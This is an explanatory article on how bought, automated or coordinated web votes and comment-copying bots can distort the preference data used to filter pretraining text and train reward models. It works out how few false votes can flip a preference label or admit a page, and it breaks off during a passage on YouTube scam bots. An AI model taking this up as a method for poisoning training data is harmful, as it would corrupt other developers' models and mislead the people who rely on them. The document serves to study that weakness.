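# Bots, False Votes and Human Preference Data from the Web

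## What is an approval signal, and when is it false?

Developers of AI language models need evidence of what people prefer to read. They can pay workers to choose the better of two answers. They can also collect evidence from the web, where people have been marking what they like for some twenty years. A reader might like a photo, upvote a comment on Reddit, star a software project on the code-hosting site GitHub, mark an answer as "accepted" on the question site Stack Exchange, or write a friendly reply. Each of these is an approval signal, which is a recorded reaction that somebody later reads as a sign that a person valued the content.

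Anyone with a script or a small budget can produce the same approval signals as real readers. A vote from a rented account adds one to the total, just as an enthusiastic reader's vote does. If a developer then trains a model on the totals, the rented account's vote slightly influences what the model learns to produce.

### Likes, upvotes, stars and scores

The signals differ in what they record. A like can only express approval, so a post without likes may be bad or may have had no readers. A developer may star a GitHub project just to find it again. An accepted answer records only the asker's judgment.

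Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums called subreddits, gives each user one vote per post or comment, up or down. The net score is the upvotes minus the downvotes, so 12 up and 4 down make 8. It doesn't show how many people voted, since 508 up and 500 down also make 8. Readers can sort by "controversial" to find items with many votes both ways. Votes also affect what later voters see, because Reddit puts the comments with the highest scores first by default. Posts are ranked by both score and age. In an example from the tutorial *What Is Reddit?*, two posts have a score of 8, and the one from 30 minutes ago appears above the one from an hour ago.

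Karma is Reddit's running total of the approval an account has received. It does not equal the sum of the account's votes. Reddit's help page, as quoted by Android Authority, calls karma "only an approximate reflection of your upvotes", and awards from other users also count towards it. People also use the word for the score of a single post, so a karma threshold in a dataset's description could refer to either. *VPO* (2024), a paper on training models with vote counts, gives the score in one widely used Reddit dataset as upvotes minus downvotes plus one. The extra point is presumably the upvote that Reddit automatically counts from a comment's own author.

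### Preference data that nobody asked for

Developers also collect preferences on purpose. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the usual arrangement. A worker chats with a model, sees two possible answers and marks which is better, often on a scale that also records by how much. The worker follows long instructions that cover many corner cases. Even a smaller contract for such data costs around $500,000, and the buyer should expect to throw out a good part of the early batches.

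Votes are nearly free by comparison. Researchers call this kind of evidence implicit, as in the title of *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (2025). The preference is implicit because the voter was reading a forum and nobody had asked them to judge answers for an AI. Someone else inferred the preference later from the votes. *PrefPalette* (2025) states this inference when it describes one comment in each pair of its Reddit data as "strictly more preferred by the community members (i.e., received more upvotes)".

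An upvote can mean that the reader laughed, agreed, felt sorry for the writer or wanted more people to see a question. A paid worker sees both answers, but a voter may have seen only one of two comments because the other was posted six hours later. Tastes also change. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (October 2026) still uses upvotes on jokes and stories as preference data, but it checks whether older votes become outdated. On joke items from after 2018, a model trained on all years scored 0.783, and the same model trained only on votes up to 2018 scored 0.741. The study also raises the possibility that a model trained on web text recognises a successful joke instead of judging it, because the web holds more copies of popular items.

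All of this applies to votes that real people cast in good faith.

### Where votes enter a model

Votes can enter a language model's training at two points. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a collection of documents, mostly from the web. The collection is too large for anyone to read, so developers use a quality filter, a rule or classifier that selects which documents to include. A filter can use votes, for instance by keeping pages that forum users linked to and upvoted.

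The second point comes later, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's RLHF Book describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and train a reward model on it. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model rates them, and the developers adjust the language model towards the highly rated answers.

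Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. Forum threads are easy to turn into pairs. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats a forum post as the prompt, randomly draws two replies with different net scores, and labels the higher-scoring reply as preferred. Unless a dataset's builders require a minimum margin, a reply with a score of 9 is labeled as preferred whether the other reply has a score of 8 or −3. Two false upvotes for the lower-scoring reply would reverse the label in the first case but not in the second.

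A reward model is a model trained on such pairs to give any response a number. (Some researchers call it a preference model.) Developers usually make one from a language model by replacing its last layer, the part that picks the next word, with a layer that puts out a single score. To get from pairs to scores they rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a hidden strength p, always positive, and takes the chance that a judge prefers A to B to be A's share of the two strengths:

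P(A preferred to B) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives the version that developers use. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, which may be any number, positive or negative. Divide the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r(A), and it becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). The function 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, so:

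P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 3.0 and answer B a score of 0.8. The gap is 2.2, so the predicted probability that a judge picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−2.2), or about 0.90. Scores of 103.0 and 100.8 would give the same probability because only the gap matters, and equal scores would give 0.5.

For each pair of responses, the training penalty, or loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner. In the example, the loss is about 0.1 if the label names A and about 2.3, some 22 times as large, if it names B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The formula includes the two responses and the label, but not who voted or why. Wrong labels are called label noise, whether they occur at random or depend on some feature of the content.

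There are older doubts about reducing preferences to a single number. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace the assumptions behind the method, including that preferences exist and that any preference can be quantified and measured. They cite a minority of economists who think measurement is prohibitively difficult because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular. A person may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. Even honest votes therefore measure preferences imprecisely, and false votes add a different kind of error.

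### When a vote is false

A false vote does not express the voter's own opinion of the content because it was automated, bought, traded or coordinated. It can be positive or negative. A downvote that a lone user casts against a rival out of spite falls outside this definition because nobody automated or arranged it.

US consumer law has a similar concept. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, in force since October 21, 2024, deals with "fake indicators of social media influence". The law firm BCLP quotes the rule's list of indicators, which includes followers, views, likes, shares and comments. An indicator is fake if it comes from a bot, an account with no real individual behind it, an account created with someone's personal details without their consent, or a hijacked account. A final clause covers any other indicator that does not reflect a real individual's or entity's activities, opinions,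 findings or experiences. That clause matters most here because it covers real people who sell votes from their own accounts.

The agency's staff also give an example of followers who are not fake. If a business hires influencers to recommend its account and their fans then follow it, those fans are real people who chose to follow. By the same reasoning, readers who arrive through a friend's link and upvote what they like cast genuine votes, while members of a group who have agreed to upvote whatever any of them posts do not. Both kinds of vote may look much the same in a site's log, so investigators have to work from patterns such as lockstep behaviour, where the same group of accounts acts on the same items within short time windows. These patterns are weaker evidence than a record of payment for votes. The rule is also narrower than a dataset builder would need, because the FTC chose not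 to cover metrics that the public cannot see, and a developer with access to those metrics could still train on them.

### Four cases that look alike

Complaints about "bots in the training data" often run together four situations that damage different things.

| Case | What it corrupts | What stays sound |
|---|---|---|
| False vote on human text | The vote | Text and authorship |
| Genuine vote on undisclosed machine text | The text, as a sample of human writing | The vote |
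| Copied comment that earns genuine votes | The authorship | The vote, and the wording as human work |
| Declared, permitted bot | Nothing, while the declaration stays attached | All three |

If a person writes a mediocre answer and buys fifty upvotes for it, the answer is still usable as human-written text. But if the bought votes lift it above a better reply, a preference pair built from the two will have the wrong label. A quality filter that relies on scores may also keep a page it would otherwise have dropped.

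Machine-written text is almost the reverse case, because readers who upvote a comment without knowing that a language model wrote it have still expressed a preference. The resulting preference pair may be usable, and paid workers in RLHF routinely compare machine-written answers. Readers lose out, as does anyone who wanted a record of how people write. In 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran undisclosed AI profiles on Reddit to test their influence on controversial topics, and many users were upset to learn that they had been talking to AI, according to the trade site Global Dating Insights. CyberInsider reports that Reddit currently sets no site-wide limit on AI-assisted content, leaves such rules mostly to individual communities, and concentrates on finding fully automated accounts. A person can therefore post machine-written text without breaking a site-wide rule.

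A comment-copying bot is an automated account that reposts or lightly rewrites other people's comments as its own. People who upvote a copied joke may well find it funny, but their approval goes to an account that didn't write it. Operators use these bots for reputation farming, which means building up an account's score and history for later use or sale. The copying also leaves near-duplicates (texts that differ only slightly) in the data, and a developer who counts them separately treats one person's comment as the work of two people.

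Many bots openly declare themselves, and these are harmless. Carlon (2022), in *DadBot and What ‘He’ Reveals About Reddit’s Everyday Platform Culture*, studied u/dadbot_3000, whose description promises "puns [and] dad jokes" and whose profile makes clear that it is a program. Other bots help moderate the site. *Understanding Reddit’s Bot Battles* (Bruns, 2024) reports on a talk by Carlon about bots that govern other bots on Reddit, so a developer who discarded every automated account would lose some of the moderators along with the spam. In March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced an [App] label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways (PPC Land, 2026). Developers register their bots to get the label, which appears on account profiles from March 31, 2026 (Help Net Security, *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*, 2026).

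The bot label is a piece of provenance, a record of where a text or vote came from, when, and from what kind of account. The label is on the account's profile, so a dataset that keeps only comments and scores omits it. For anyone who uses that dataset, the declared bot's jokes are undisclosed machine text.

The cases also combine. An operator who buys upvotes for a copied comment has corrupted the vote and the authorship together.

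### What people mean by "bot"

The word "bot" covers a script that posts all night without supervision, a person who runs a dozen accounts with a scheduling tool, a worker who taps "like" by hand for a fee, and a user who keeps posting the same thing because it is funny. The paid worker is human but produces false votes all day, while the user who repeats a joke may produce none and still look far more automated than the worker.

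*On the Internet no-one knows you're not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026) uses "botting" to mean repetitive posting, whether manual, semi-automated or fully automated. It studies accounts with names built on "Anus_Fungi" that spread across Reddit in 2020 and 2021, replying to people with a single mushroom emoji. The accounts looked like bots, and users set up a subreddit, r/stopanusfungi, to oppose them.

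Graham and Carlon collected 9,728 of the mushroom comments from January 2020 to March 2023 from an archive of Reddit data, which they checked against Reddit's own interface. They identified 155 "fungi" accounts from naming habits, posting patterns, volunteers' lists of banned bots and manual review. Of these accounts, 83.2% posted ten or fewer mushroom comments, and 8.4% posted more than twenty. The accounts tended to keep to a few favourite subreddits and showed little sign of a coordinated mass campaign. Graham and Carlon conclude that the invasion consisted largely of people imitating one another.

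Low posting volume fits human imitators well, but it does not prove that a person typed any given mushroom, because a cautious script could post just as rarely. Graham and Carlon accept this and treat the difficulty of telling human from bot as a finding. Their study therefore gives no percentage of human accounts that would apply to the rest of Reddit. An in-joke is also a poor guide to commercial spam, and they note that other work links manual botting to money and fame. Still, the case gives good reason to distrust a bot count based on repetition alone or on a list of accounts that annoyed users reported.

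Graham and Carlon also found that the fungi accounts targeted r/stopanusfungi itself more than any other subreddit, and that users there rarely downvoted their posts and often upvoted them. They read this as a community playfully indulging what it claimed to oppose. If so, those upvotes were genuine by any of the definitions above. But a developer who paired one of those mushrooms with a longer, lower-scoring reply would still train a reward model to treat the mushroom as the better answer.

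## How do votes become training data?

A forum thread is a list of comments, each with a score. To train on it, a developer needs a rule for which differences in score count as a preference, or for how high a score must be for a text to be kept. Several research groups have published their rules in detail, so anyone can work out how many votes it takes to change a label or add a page to the dataset. The number ranges from one to dozens, depending on the rule.

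### StackExchange scores on a logarithmic scale

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early recipe meant to produce good reward models without buying huge numbers of human judgments. The recipe adds a stage called preference model pre-training between ordinary pretraining and the final training on human preferences. A dataset for the new stage typically held millions of pairs from public websites, while one for the final stage held thousands or tens of thousands.

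Most of the pairs came from StackExchange, where each answer got a score by this rule:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

"Upvotes" here must mean upvotes minus downvotes, because an answer with a negative count received a score of −1. For each question, the researchers drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions without such a pair. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

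The logarithm makes the first few upvotes count far more than later ones. An answer with no upvotes scores 0, and a single upvote raises it to 1. Answers with 5 to 10 upvotes all score 3, so they tie and never form a pair with each other. Answers with 90 to 180 all score 7. One false upvote can therefore put an answer with no other upvotes ahead of one with none, while an answer with 100 upvotes would need 81 more to gain a point. Acceptance adds a point at any level, about as much as doubling the upvotes, and it depends only on the asker's account. Someone who asked a question from one account and answered it from another could award themselves that point.

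The rule for Reddit was simpler. Askell and colleagues took two comment sequences from the same post that differed only in their last comment, and labelled the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They used only about fifty subreddits that they believed had the best data, including AskHistorians, askscience, gaming and Showerthoughts. They also removed deleted comments and comments from bots, which left 1.1 million training pairs. They couldn't filter out votes cast by bots in the same way, because a public archive of Reddit has a total for each comment and no list of who voted.

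A third source, Wikipedia's edit history, involved no votes. It marks many edits as reversals of suspected vandalism, and the researchers treated the restored text as better than the vandalised text. After they added 1.4 million of these pairs, StackExchange made up about 70% of the mixture.

Two details of the training affect what a vote can do. The first is that the model also learned to imitate the winners. Askell and colleagues minimised a sum of two losses:

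total loss = preference loss + language-modelling loss on the better text

The first term is the usual loss for preference pairs, and the second trains the model to predict the better text word by word. The extra training stage helped consistently when it used both terms. With the preference loss alone, it carried over poorly to later tasks and was often worse than leaving the stage out. Askell and colleagues suspected that the preference loss alone teaches the model trivial features such as length. When both terms are used, a bought vote that decides a pair trains the model both to rate the promoted text highly and to produce it.

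The other detail affects how easily later training can change the ranking the model has learned. The researchers split each pair "A beats B" into two new pairs. In one, A labelled "good" beats A labelled "bad". In the other, B labelled "bad" beats B labelled "good". The model then learns to sort texts into good and bad instead of putting them in a full order. With only 500 pairs for the final training, this version was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average than the ranked version, and with 5,000 pairs it was about 2 points more accurate. Their explanation is that the model often has to unlearn one site's ranking before it can learn another task's. If they are right, later training on human judgments also overwrites some of what the model learned from the votes, including some of the errors. They did not test this with false votes.

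### Using the clock

A comment posted in the first ten minutes of a thread has more readers than one posted the next day, and so it has more chances to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues built from Reddit, uses posting times to correct for this. If the later of two comments has the higher score, it becomes the preferred one. If the earlier comment has the higher score, SHP leaves the pair out, since the lead might come from visibility alone. (One line in the dataset's description gives the time order the wrong way round, but its introduction and its data fields agree on the rule as given here.)

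Suppose one person answers a cooking question at 9 a.m. and gets a score of 12, and another answers at noon and gets 30. The two answers form a pair, with the noon answer marked as preferred. If the scores were reversed, the answers would not be paired.

SHP has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits where people ask for help or explanations, such as askculinary and legaladvice. The posts date from before 2023 and have a score of at least 10. Each comment has a score of at least 2, which is one net upvote above the starting score of 1. The builders excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the post's author. They found the posts by taking up to 1,000 top-scoring posts from each subreddit and searching for 25 similar posts for each one, so votes also influenced which questions entered the dataset.

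The timing rule accounts for honest readers who never scrolled down, but it doesn't protect against someone who buys votes for a late comment. The rule treats a late comment that overtakes everything above it as good evidence. SHP takes up to 50 comments from a post, so a bought comment that arrives last and reaches the top could be the preferred one in 49 pairs. Under the rule that Askell and colleagues used for Reddit, each post supplied only one pair.

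SHP's builders give advice that would limit this, though for other reasons. They suggest training only on pairs where one score is at least twice the other. They also suggest taking no more than five pairs from any post, because a model easily overfits to comments it sees repeatedly. Wang and colleagues, whose much larger collection is described below, found that the size of the vote gap made little difference to their results.

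The dataset's description also acknowledges that Reddit's public scores influence later voters. A high score attracts further upvotes, so the final scores may differ from those readers would have given without seeing earlier votes. A false vote cast early could therefore attract more genuine votes.

A language model that the builders trained on all 18 subreddits picked the preferred comment in 72 to 73% of test pairs, with results between 65 and 80% on individual subreddits. They warn that a model trained on one subreddit does badly on an unrelated one, which is a reason to collect data from each community separately. Some of the resulting sets are small. *ComPO* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to particular communities, lists 242,485 training examples by subreddit, including 1,881 from labouruk, 553 from sino and 382 from askeconomics. A group that votes together in a few threads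 could decide a noticeable share of the labels in a set of that size.

### Fifteen million pairs

The largest published collection of this kind is WorldPM, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. Wang and colleagues gathered as many StackExchange posts, replies and votes as they could and made about 15 million pairs. They ranked the replies in each pair by net score, counting the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote. Acceptance therefore counts for much less than in Anthropic's method. It raises a reply from 100 votes to 101, whereas Askell and colleagues would have scored that reply the same as an unaccepted one with at least 181 votes.

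Most StackExchange questions have only one reply, and many replies have no upvotes, so Wang and colleagues had to discard much of what they collected. Because most replies have fewer than ten upvotes, the two replies in many pairs must differ by only one or two votes.

The team trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on the pairs. As the training data grew, the models steadily improved at spotting replies with planted errors and replies that read well but missed the question. The larger models also improved on mathematics and programming questions with checkable answers. More data brought no clear gain on tests of people's subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues think style partly explains this, because people in casual comparisons tend to like long, heavily formatted answers, and the models relied less on such features as training went on.

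The votes used to train WorldPM also affected a company's own training process. The Qwen team trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on its in-house preference data, starting one of them from WorldPM, and used each to train a language model. The language model trained with the WorldPM-based reward model scored 64.5 on the company's coding test, compared with 56.6 for the other, and 71.4 on open-ended questions, compared with 70.3. StackExchange users did not know their votes would be used this way, and anyone who had bought votes there would not have known either.

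Before choosing StackExchange, Wang and colleagues compared it with Reddit and Quora, a general question-and-answer site. They took 800,000 pairs from each and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which each resulting reward model chose the right response; random guessing would score 50. RewardBench, RMB and RM-Bench are collections of test pairs for reward models, and PPE-Human consists of choices that visitors to Chatbot Arena made between two chatbots' answers.

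| Training pairs | RewardBench | RMB | RM-Bench | PPE-Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 84.4 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 62.8 |
| Reddit | 77.0 | 59.5 | 60.7 | 55.1 |
| Quora | 69.0 | 66.1 | 60.9 | 60.2 |
| Quora, after filtering | 85.4 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 62.2 |

The first three rows don't rank the sites by how many bots they have. Nobody counted false votes on any of the three, and the sites also differ in what people ask, how strictly moderators delete weak answers, and whether voters reward a correct answer or a funny one. Wang and colleagues point to StackExchange's stricter quality control. The order of Reddit and Quora even depends on the test, since Reddit scores eight points higher on RewardBench but more than six points lower on RMB.

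The fourth row looks more suggestive. The team ran the Quora pairs through an existing reward model and removed every pair where that model disagreed with the votes. A new model trained on the remaining pairs scored 16 points higher on RewardBench, matching the one trained on StackExchange. The same filter raised the StackExchange model's score by only half a point. So the votes that conflicted with the existing model hurt the results much more in the Quora data than in the StackExchange data.

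Wang and colleagues first assumed that forum votes were noisy, but they changed their minds after training on the pairs that the filter had discarded. A model trained on the pairs rejected most firmly got 15.8% of RewardBench pairs right, so reversing its answers would have scored 84.2%. Random errors would have pulled the score towards 50%. The team concluded that the filter sorts pairs by whether they agree with the existing reward model, and that developers should treat the pairs that contradict it as genuine human preferences.

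The conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A model trained on pairs chosen because a reward model disagrees with their labels will learn the opposite of that reward model's preferences, whether the labels came from sincere readers with different priorities or from rented accounts, and the filter did not take into account who voted. The experiment does show that agreement with a reward model is not enough on its own to tell a false vote from an unusual opinion.

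### Votes on replies to people in crisis

Developers were still training on Reddit votes in 2026. In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) built a writing assistant for people who reply to others in distress. They wanted a small model that a support organisation could run on its own machines, without sending sensitive posts to an outside company. Their data consisted of more than 310,000 post-comment pairs from r/SuicideWatch, a closely moderated subreddit for people with suicidal thoughts.

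Kim and colleagues used the votes twice. In the first step, they trained the model to imitate up to three top comments per post, each with a score of at least 2, which gave 42,503 examples. In the second step, they made preference pairs. They paired a preferred comment from the top 2% by score with a rejected one from the bottom 15%, requiring a gap of at least 15 points. They also made pairs in which one of the two best human comments was preferred and a reply written by the model after the first step was rejected. Altogether there were 4,390 pairs.

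The pairs went straight into training the language model, without a separate reward model. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but computes the score r from the language model itself:

r(reply) = β × log( P_new(reply) / P_old(reply) )

P_new is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, P_old is the probability it gave the reply before this step, and β is a constant, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.05. To raise an upvoted reply's score above its rival's, training has to make the upvoted reply relatively more likely. A wrong label therefore changes what the model writes without there being a reward model that someone could inspect first.

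A difference of 15 points is hard to fake with one or two accounts. The imitation step is much easier to influence, because a score of 2 may take only one net upvote.

Paid participants then rated replies from 1 to 5. The original Reddit comments averaged 2.9 for empathy and 3.1 for safety, while the vote-trained model averaged 4.4 and 4.5. GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, averaged 4.3 and 4.5. These ratings don't show how much the votes contributed, because participants did not compare the vote-trained model with the model it started from. That earlier model had already been trained to follow instructions, so it may already have had some of the advantage over Reddit comments.

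Kim and colleagues note that an upvote may reflect what comforts onlookers more than what comforts the person who is suffering. They also trained the model further on 675 pairs from the paid ratings, and they recommend combining community votes with direct human evaluation. They warn against using the method in communities that reward toxic behaviour. Organised voting could also reward toxic behaviour in a well-behaved community, but their paper does not examine that case.

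### Votes that decide what a model reads

Votes were used to select pretraining data before they were used to train reward models. In 2019 OpenAI needed a large collection of web pages for its language model GPT-2. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, was big enough but full of unintelligible pages, and paying people to sort it would have cost too much. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, instead collected every page outside Reddit that was linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 karma. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains the threshold as a rough sign that other users had found the link interesting, "whether educational or funny".

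The rule produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates, Wikipedia articles and some unusable pages, Radford and colleagues had slightly more than 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, which they named WebText.

If "karma" means the post's score, and the score starts at 1, then two net upvotes were enough to add a page to GPT-2's training data. A page with 3 karma counted as much as one with 30,000. Reddit users voted on a post, which might be just a headline and a link, but the model was trained on the whole linked page. Anyone with three accounts could have submitted a page of advertising and given it the votes it needed. Few people outside the field in 2017 expected a language model to be trained on such a page, so they had little reason to do this to influence one, but marketers already had other reasons to promote links on Reddit.

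Later corpora applied similar thresholds to Reddit's own text. *Dolma* (2024) describes an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining research, of which 80 billion come from Reddit. Its builders started with 378 million posts and comments and removed comments with a net score below 3. They did this partly for quality, but also because, according to the paper, low-scoring comments tend to sit deep inside long exchanges or lead to heated arguments.

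Dolma used votes as one of several filters. It also dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, everything from a list of 26,123 banned or pornographic subreddits, and exact duplicates. A mushroom emoji would therefore have been excluded for its length, whatever its score. A few false votes are most likely to help a long comment in ordinary prose with a score of 1 or 2, just below the cutoff.

A GitHub star is the equivalent of an upvote for computer code. Dolma contains 411 billion tokens of code, and its builders borrowed a set of rules that drops projects with few or no stars. In their tests, adding these rules to an older set improved the trained models. But the borrowed rules also cover comments in the code and web-page files, so the improvement can't be attributed to the star rule.

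Ben Allal, Li and colleagues had tested stars separately for their 2023 code model SantaCoder. Training only on projects with at least five stars made the model significantly worse, which explains their paper's subtitle, "don't reach for the stars!" Stars can be faked, as a later section describes, but this could happen even if every star were real, because a star threshold discards a lot of code and popularity may have little to do with whether a file is good to learn from.

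### A classifier that learned from upvoted answers

DataComp-LM (DCLM), a benchmark for ways of selecting pretraining data, uses votes less directly. Its developers used votes to help pick examples of good text. They then trained a small program to recognise such text and used it to choose the pages.

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) summarises the method. The positive examples were machine-written instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5, and questions with their top-scoring answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. An ELI5 thread qualified only if its best comment had a score of at least 5. The negative examples were random web pages. The developers trained fastText, a fast text classifier, on both groups to find which words and phrases separate them. They then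 used it to score every document in the web collection and kept the top 10%.

In tests with 7-billion-parameter models, training on the pages this method selected gave an average score of 41.0 on a set of standard tasks. Using Wikipedia as the positive examples gave 35.7. Using OpenWebText2, an open collection modeled on WebText, gave the lowest score, 34.7. Its pages were also chosen using Reddit votes, so votes alone can't explain the method's advantage. The developers stress the question-and-answer format, and half of the method doesn't involve voters.

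A false vote affects this system only indirectly. It might add a poor answer to the roughly 200,000 positive examples, which would slightly change the weights the classifier gives to certain words and, in turn, which pages pass. Two votes could admit a chosen page under WebText's rule, but here they can alter only one of the 200,000 examples, and the voter can't choose which page benefits. A campaign would need to get the same kind of wording into a large number of top answers to have a noticeable effect on the classifier.

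*Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the words that most lower the classifier's score for a page. "Comment", "Posted" and "Comments" are near the top, and "Leave", "Click", "blog" and "Buy" are further down. So a classifier trained partly on Reddit answers gives lower scores to pages with the words that usually surround a comment box, probably because the ELI5 examples contained the questions and answers without the buttons and dates of a web page.

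The ELI5 examples also have an ordinary bias toward early comments, which collect more votes. SHP's builders object to an older ELI5 dataset for this reason, since it gives only comments and scores. Choosing each thread's top-scoring answer has the same weakness, so some of the text that defined "good" for DCLM must have scored highest partly because it was posted early.

Researchers have continued to use the classifier as a point of comparison since the project that produced it ended. *Predictive Data Selection* compared it with newer selection methods in March 2025, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification* still described it as a strong way of scoring data in September 2026. These research papers don't show that any commercial developer trains on the classifier's output.

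### When people cast the votes

A dataset can only contain bot activity from before its builders copied the site. Data copied before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 will contain far less machine-written text, because ChatGPT made it easy for anyone to produce fluent comments in bulk. The older data may well still contain false votes, since operators could already buy votes, run several accounts and copy other people's comments.

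For some collections the builders give a cut-off. For the others the publication date sets an upper limit.

| Collection | Use of votes | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| WebText | Admits linked pages | Links created by December 2017 |
| Pairs of Askell and colleagues | Label preference pairs | Before December 2021 |
| SHP | Label preference pairs | Posts made before 2023 |
| *Dolma* | Removes low-scoring comments | March 2023 |
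| DCLM's ELI5 examples | Choose positive examples | 2024, by publication |
| WorldPM | Label preference pairs | 2025, by publication |
| Pairs of Kim and colleagues | Label preference pairs | 2026, by publication |

WebText is older than GPT-2, so the text behind its links includes almost nothing written by modern language models. Dolma's Reddit data covers more than seventeen years from December 2005, and only the last four months follow ChatGPT's release. WorldPM and LLUMI may both include votes from the period when bot operators could use chatbots to write for them. How much of either collection falls in that period depends on when its builders copied the data, which can't be determined from a publication date.

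A copied dataset also keeps the scores from the time it was copied. If a site later discovers a group of false accounts and cancels their votes, the scores on its pages may change, but old copies will still include those votes. A developer who downloads data like WorldPM's today may be training on votes that the site has since cancelled.

### How much of today's training depends on votes?

Reward models probably depend on votes much less than the number of published recipes for using them suggests. Projects that use votes seldom use them alone. Askell and colleagues used them to prepare a model for later training on human judgments, and the Qwen team did the same with WorldPM. Kim and colleagues paid people to rate replies after using the votes.

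Other developers don't use votes. The Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, released in 2025, learned from preference pairs that people and language models had labelled together. HelpSteer2, one of the datasets on which Wang and colleagues tested WorldPM, has about 7,000 comparisons from trained annotators who followed written guidelines. False votes on a forum can't directly change these labels, although a language model that supplies labels may have learned from forum text.

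There is also a technical reason for the preference. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that preference data works best when the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, because each model has its own tendencies and mistakes. Reddit and StackExchange pairs are written by people, so they can teach a reward model what readers generally like but contain few examples of the particular errors a new chatbot makes.

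Developers of the leading commercial models disclose little about their preference data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it, if any, comes from forum votes. Forum votes would count as human labels, and according to Lambert's textbook, even the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown.

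## How do comment-copying and reputation-farming bots work?

A new Reddit account is of little use to an advertiser or a scammer, because some communities only accept accounts above a certain age and readers may ignore a stranger with no karma. In reputation farming, the operator deals with both problems by posting harmless comments from the account until it has enough karma. The operator may copy the comments from other users, pay people to post them or have a language model generate them.

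### The life of a farmed account

*Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) describes the early stages of reputation farming first-hand. Its researchers needed believable accounts for an experiment on Reddit, so they created five and posted regularly in gaming communities such as r/HadesTheGame, where they made constructive comments and chatted with other players. After a few weeks each account had about 100 karma, which the researchers considered enough to look credible. They call this karma farming, describe it as common, and say that they followed Reddit's policy. The players who upvoted them were presumably sincere, but they were upvoting comments about games, and the researchers wanted the karma to make the accounts credible to people arguing about the climate.

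Commercial operators want the same result with less effort, and copying is an obvious shortcut. A comment that readers have already upvoted will probably please others too, and the operator doesn't need to know anything about the subject.

Finally, the operator uses or sells the account. In 2024, 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* described a trade in old Reddit accounts with high karma, which marketers wanted because such accounts look trustworthy. The buyer gets the account's age, karma and history. A dataset that keeps only comments and scores doesn't record the sale, and without account names a developer can't connect the account's early jokes to its later advertisements.

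Lists of known bots are not much help in finding farmed accounts. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,389 bots that Reddit users had each rated at least ten times by replying "good bot" or "bad bot" to their comments. It sorted them into 18 types, such as moderation bots, gaming bots and bots that post about politics. Sun and colleagues warn that their list mostly contains long-lived, helpful programs, because covert bots may delete their accounts before they collect ten ratings. Some of the listed bots were built on GPT-2 and talked to one another in dedicated subreddits in late 2020 and early 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT. Much of this conversation was in subreddits whose names made clear that it was machine-written.

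### Copied comments on YouTube

The most detailed study of comment copying, *Evolving Bots* (Na, Cho and Shin, 2023), covers YouTube, where there is no karma to farm and bots copy comments to get noticed. These bots, which Na, Cho and Shin call social scam bots, repost comments that viewers already like, sometimes with small changes. Each comment looks like an ordinary remark about the video and contains no link, but a viewer who clicks on the account's name finds a profile page advertising a scam, usually a fake dating site or an offer of free video game currency.

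In August 2022 the researchers took a list of the top 1,000 YouTube creators in the United States and collected comments from each creator's 50 latest videos. They took up to 1,000 comments per video in YouTube's default order, which puts "top comments" first. This gave them 22.5 million comments by 12.5 million accounts on 45,322 videos.

The researchers couldn't inspect 12.5 million profiles, so they began by looking for similar comments. They used a language model, which they had trained further on YouTube comments, to turn each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Comments with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a clustering program could group the comments whose embeddings were close together. The researchers treated every comment in a group as a possible bot comment.

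To test this step, three security specialists labelled a sample of 24,706 comments and marked 3,464 as suspicious. The specialists had marked 64% of the comments that the clustering flagged (its precision), and the clustering found 82% of the comments they had marked (its recall). Many of the flagged comments were innocent, partly because a group of copies usually includes the original.

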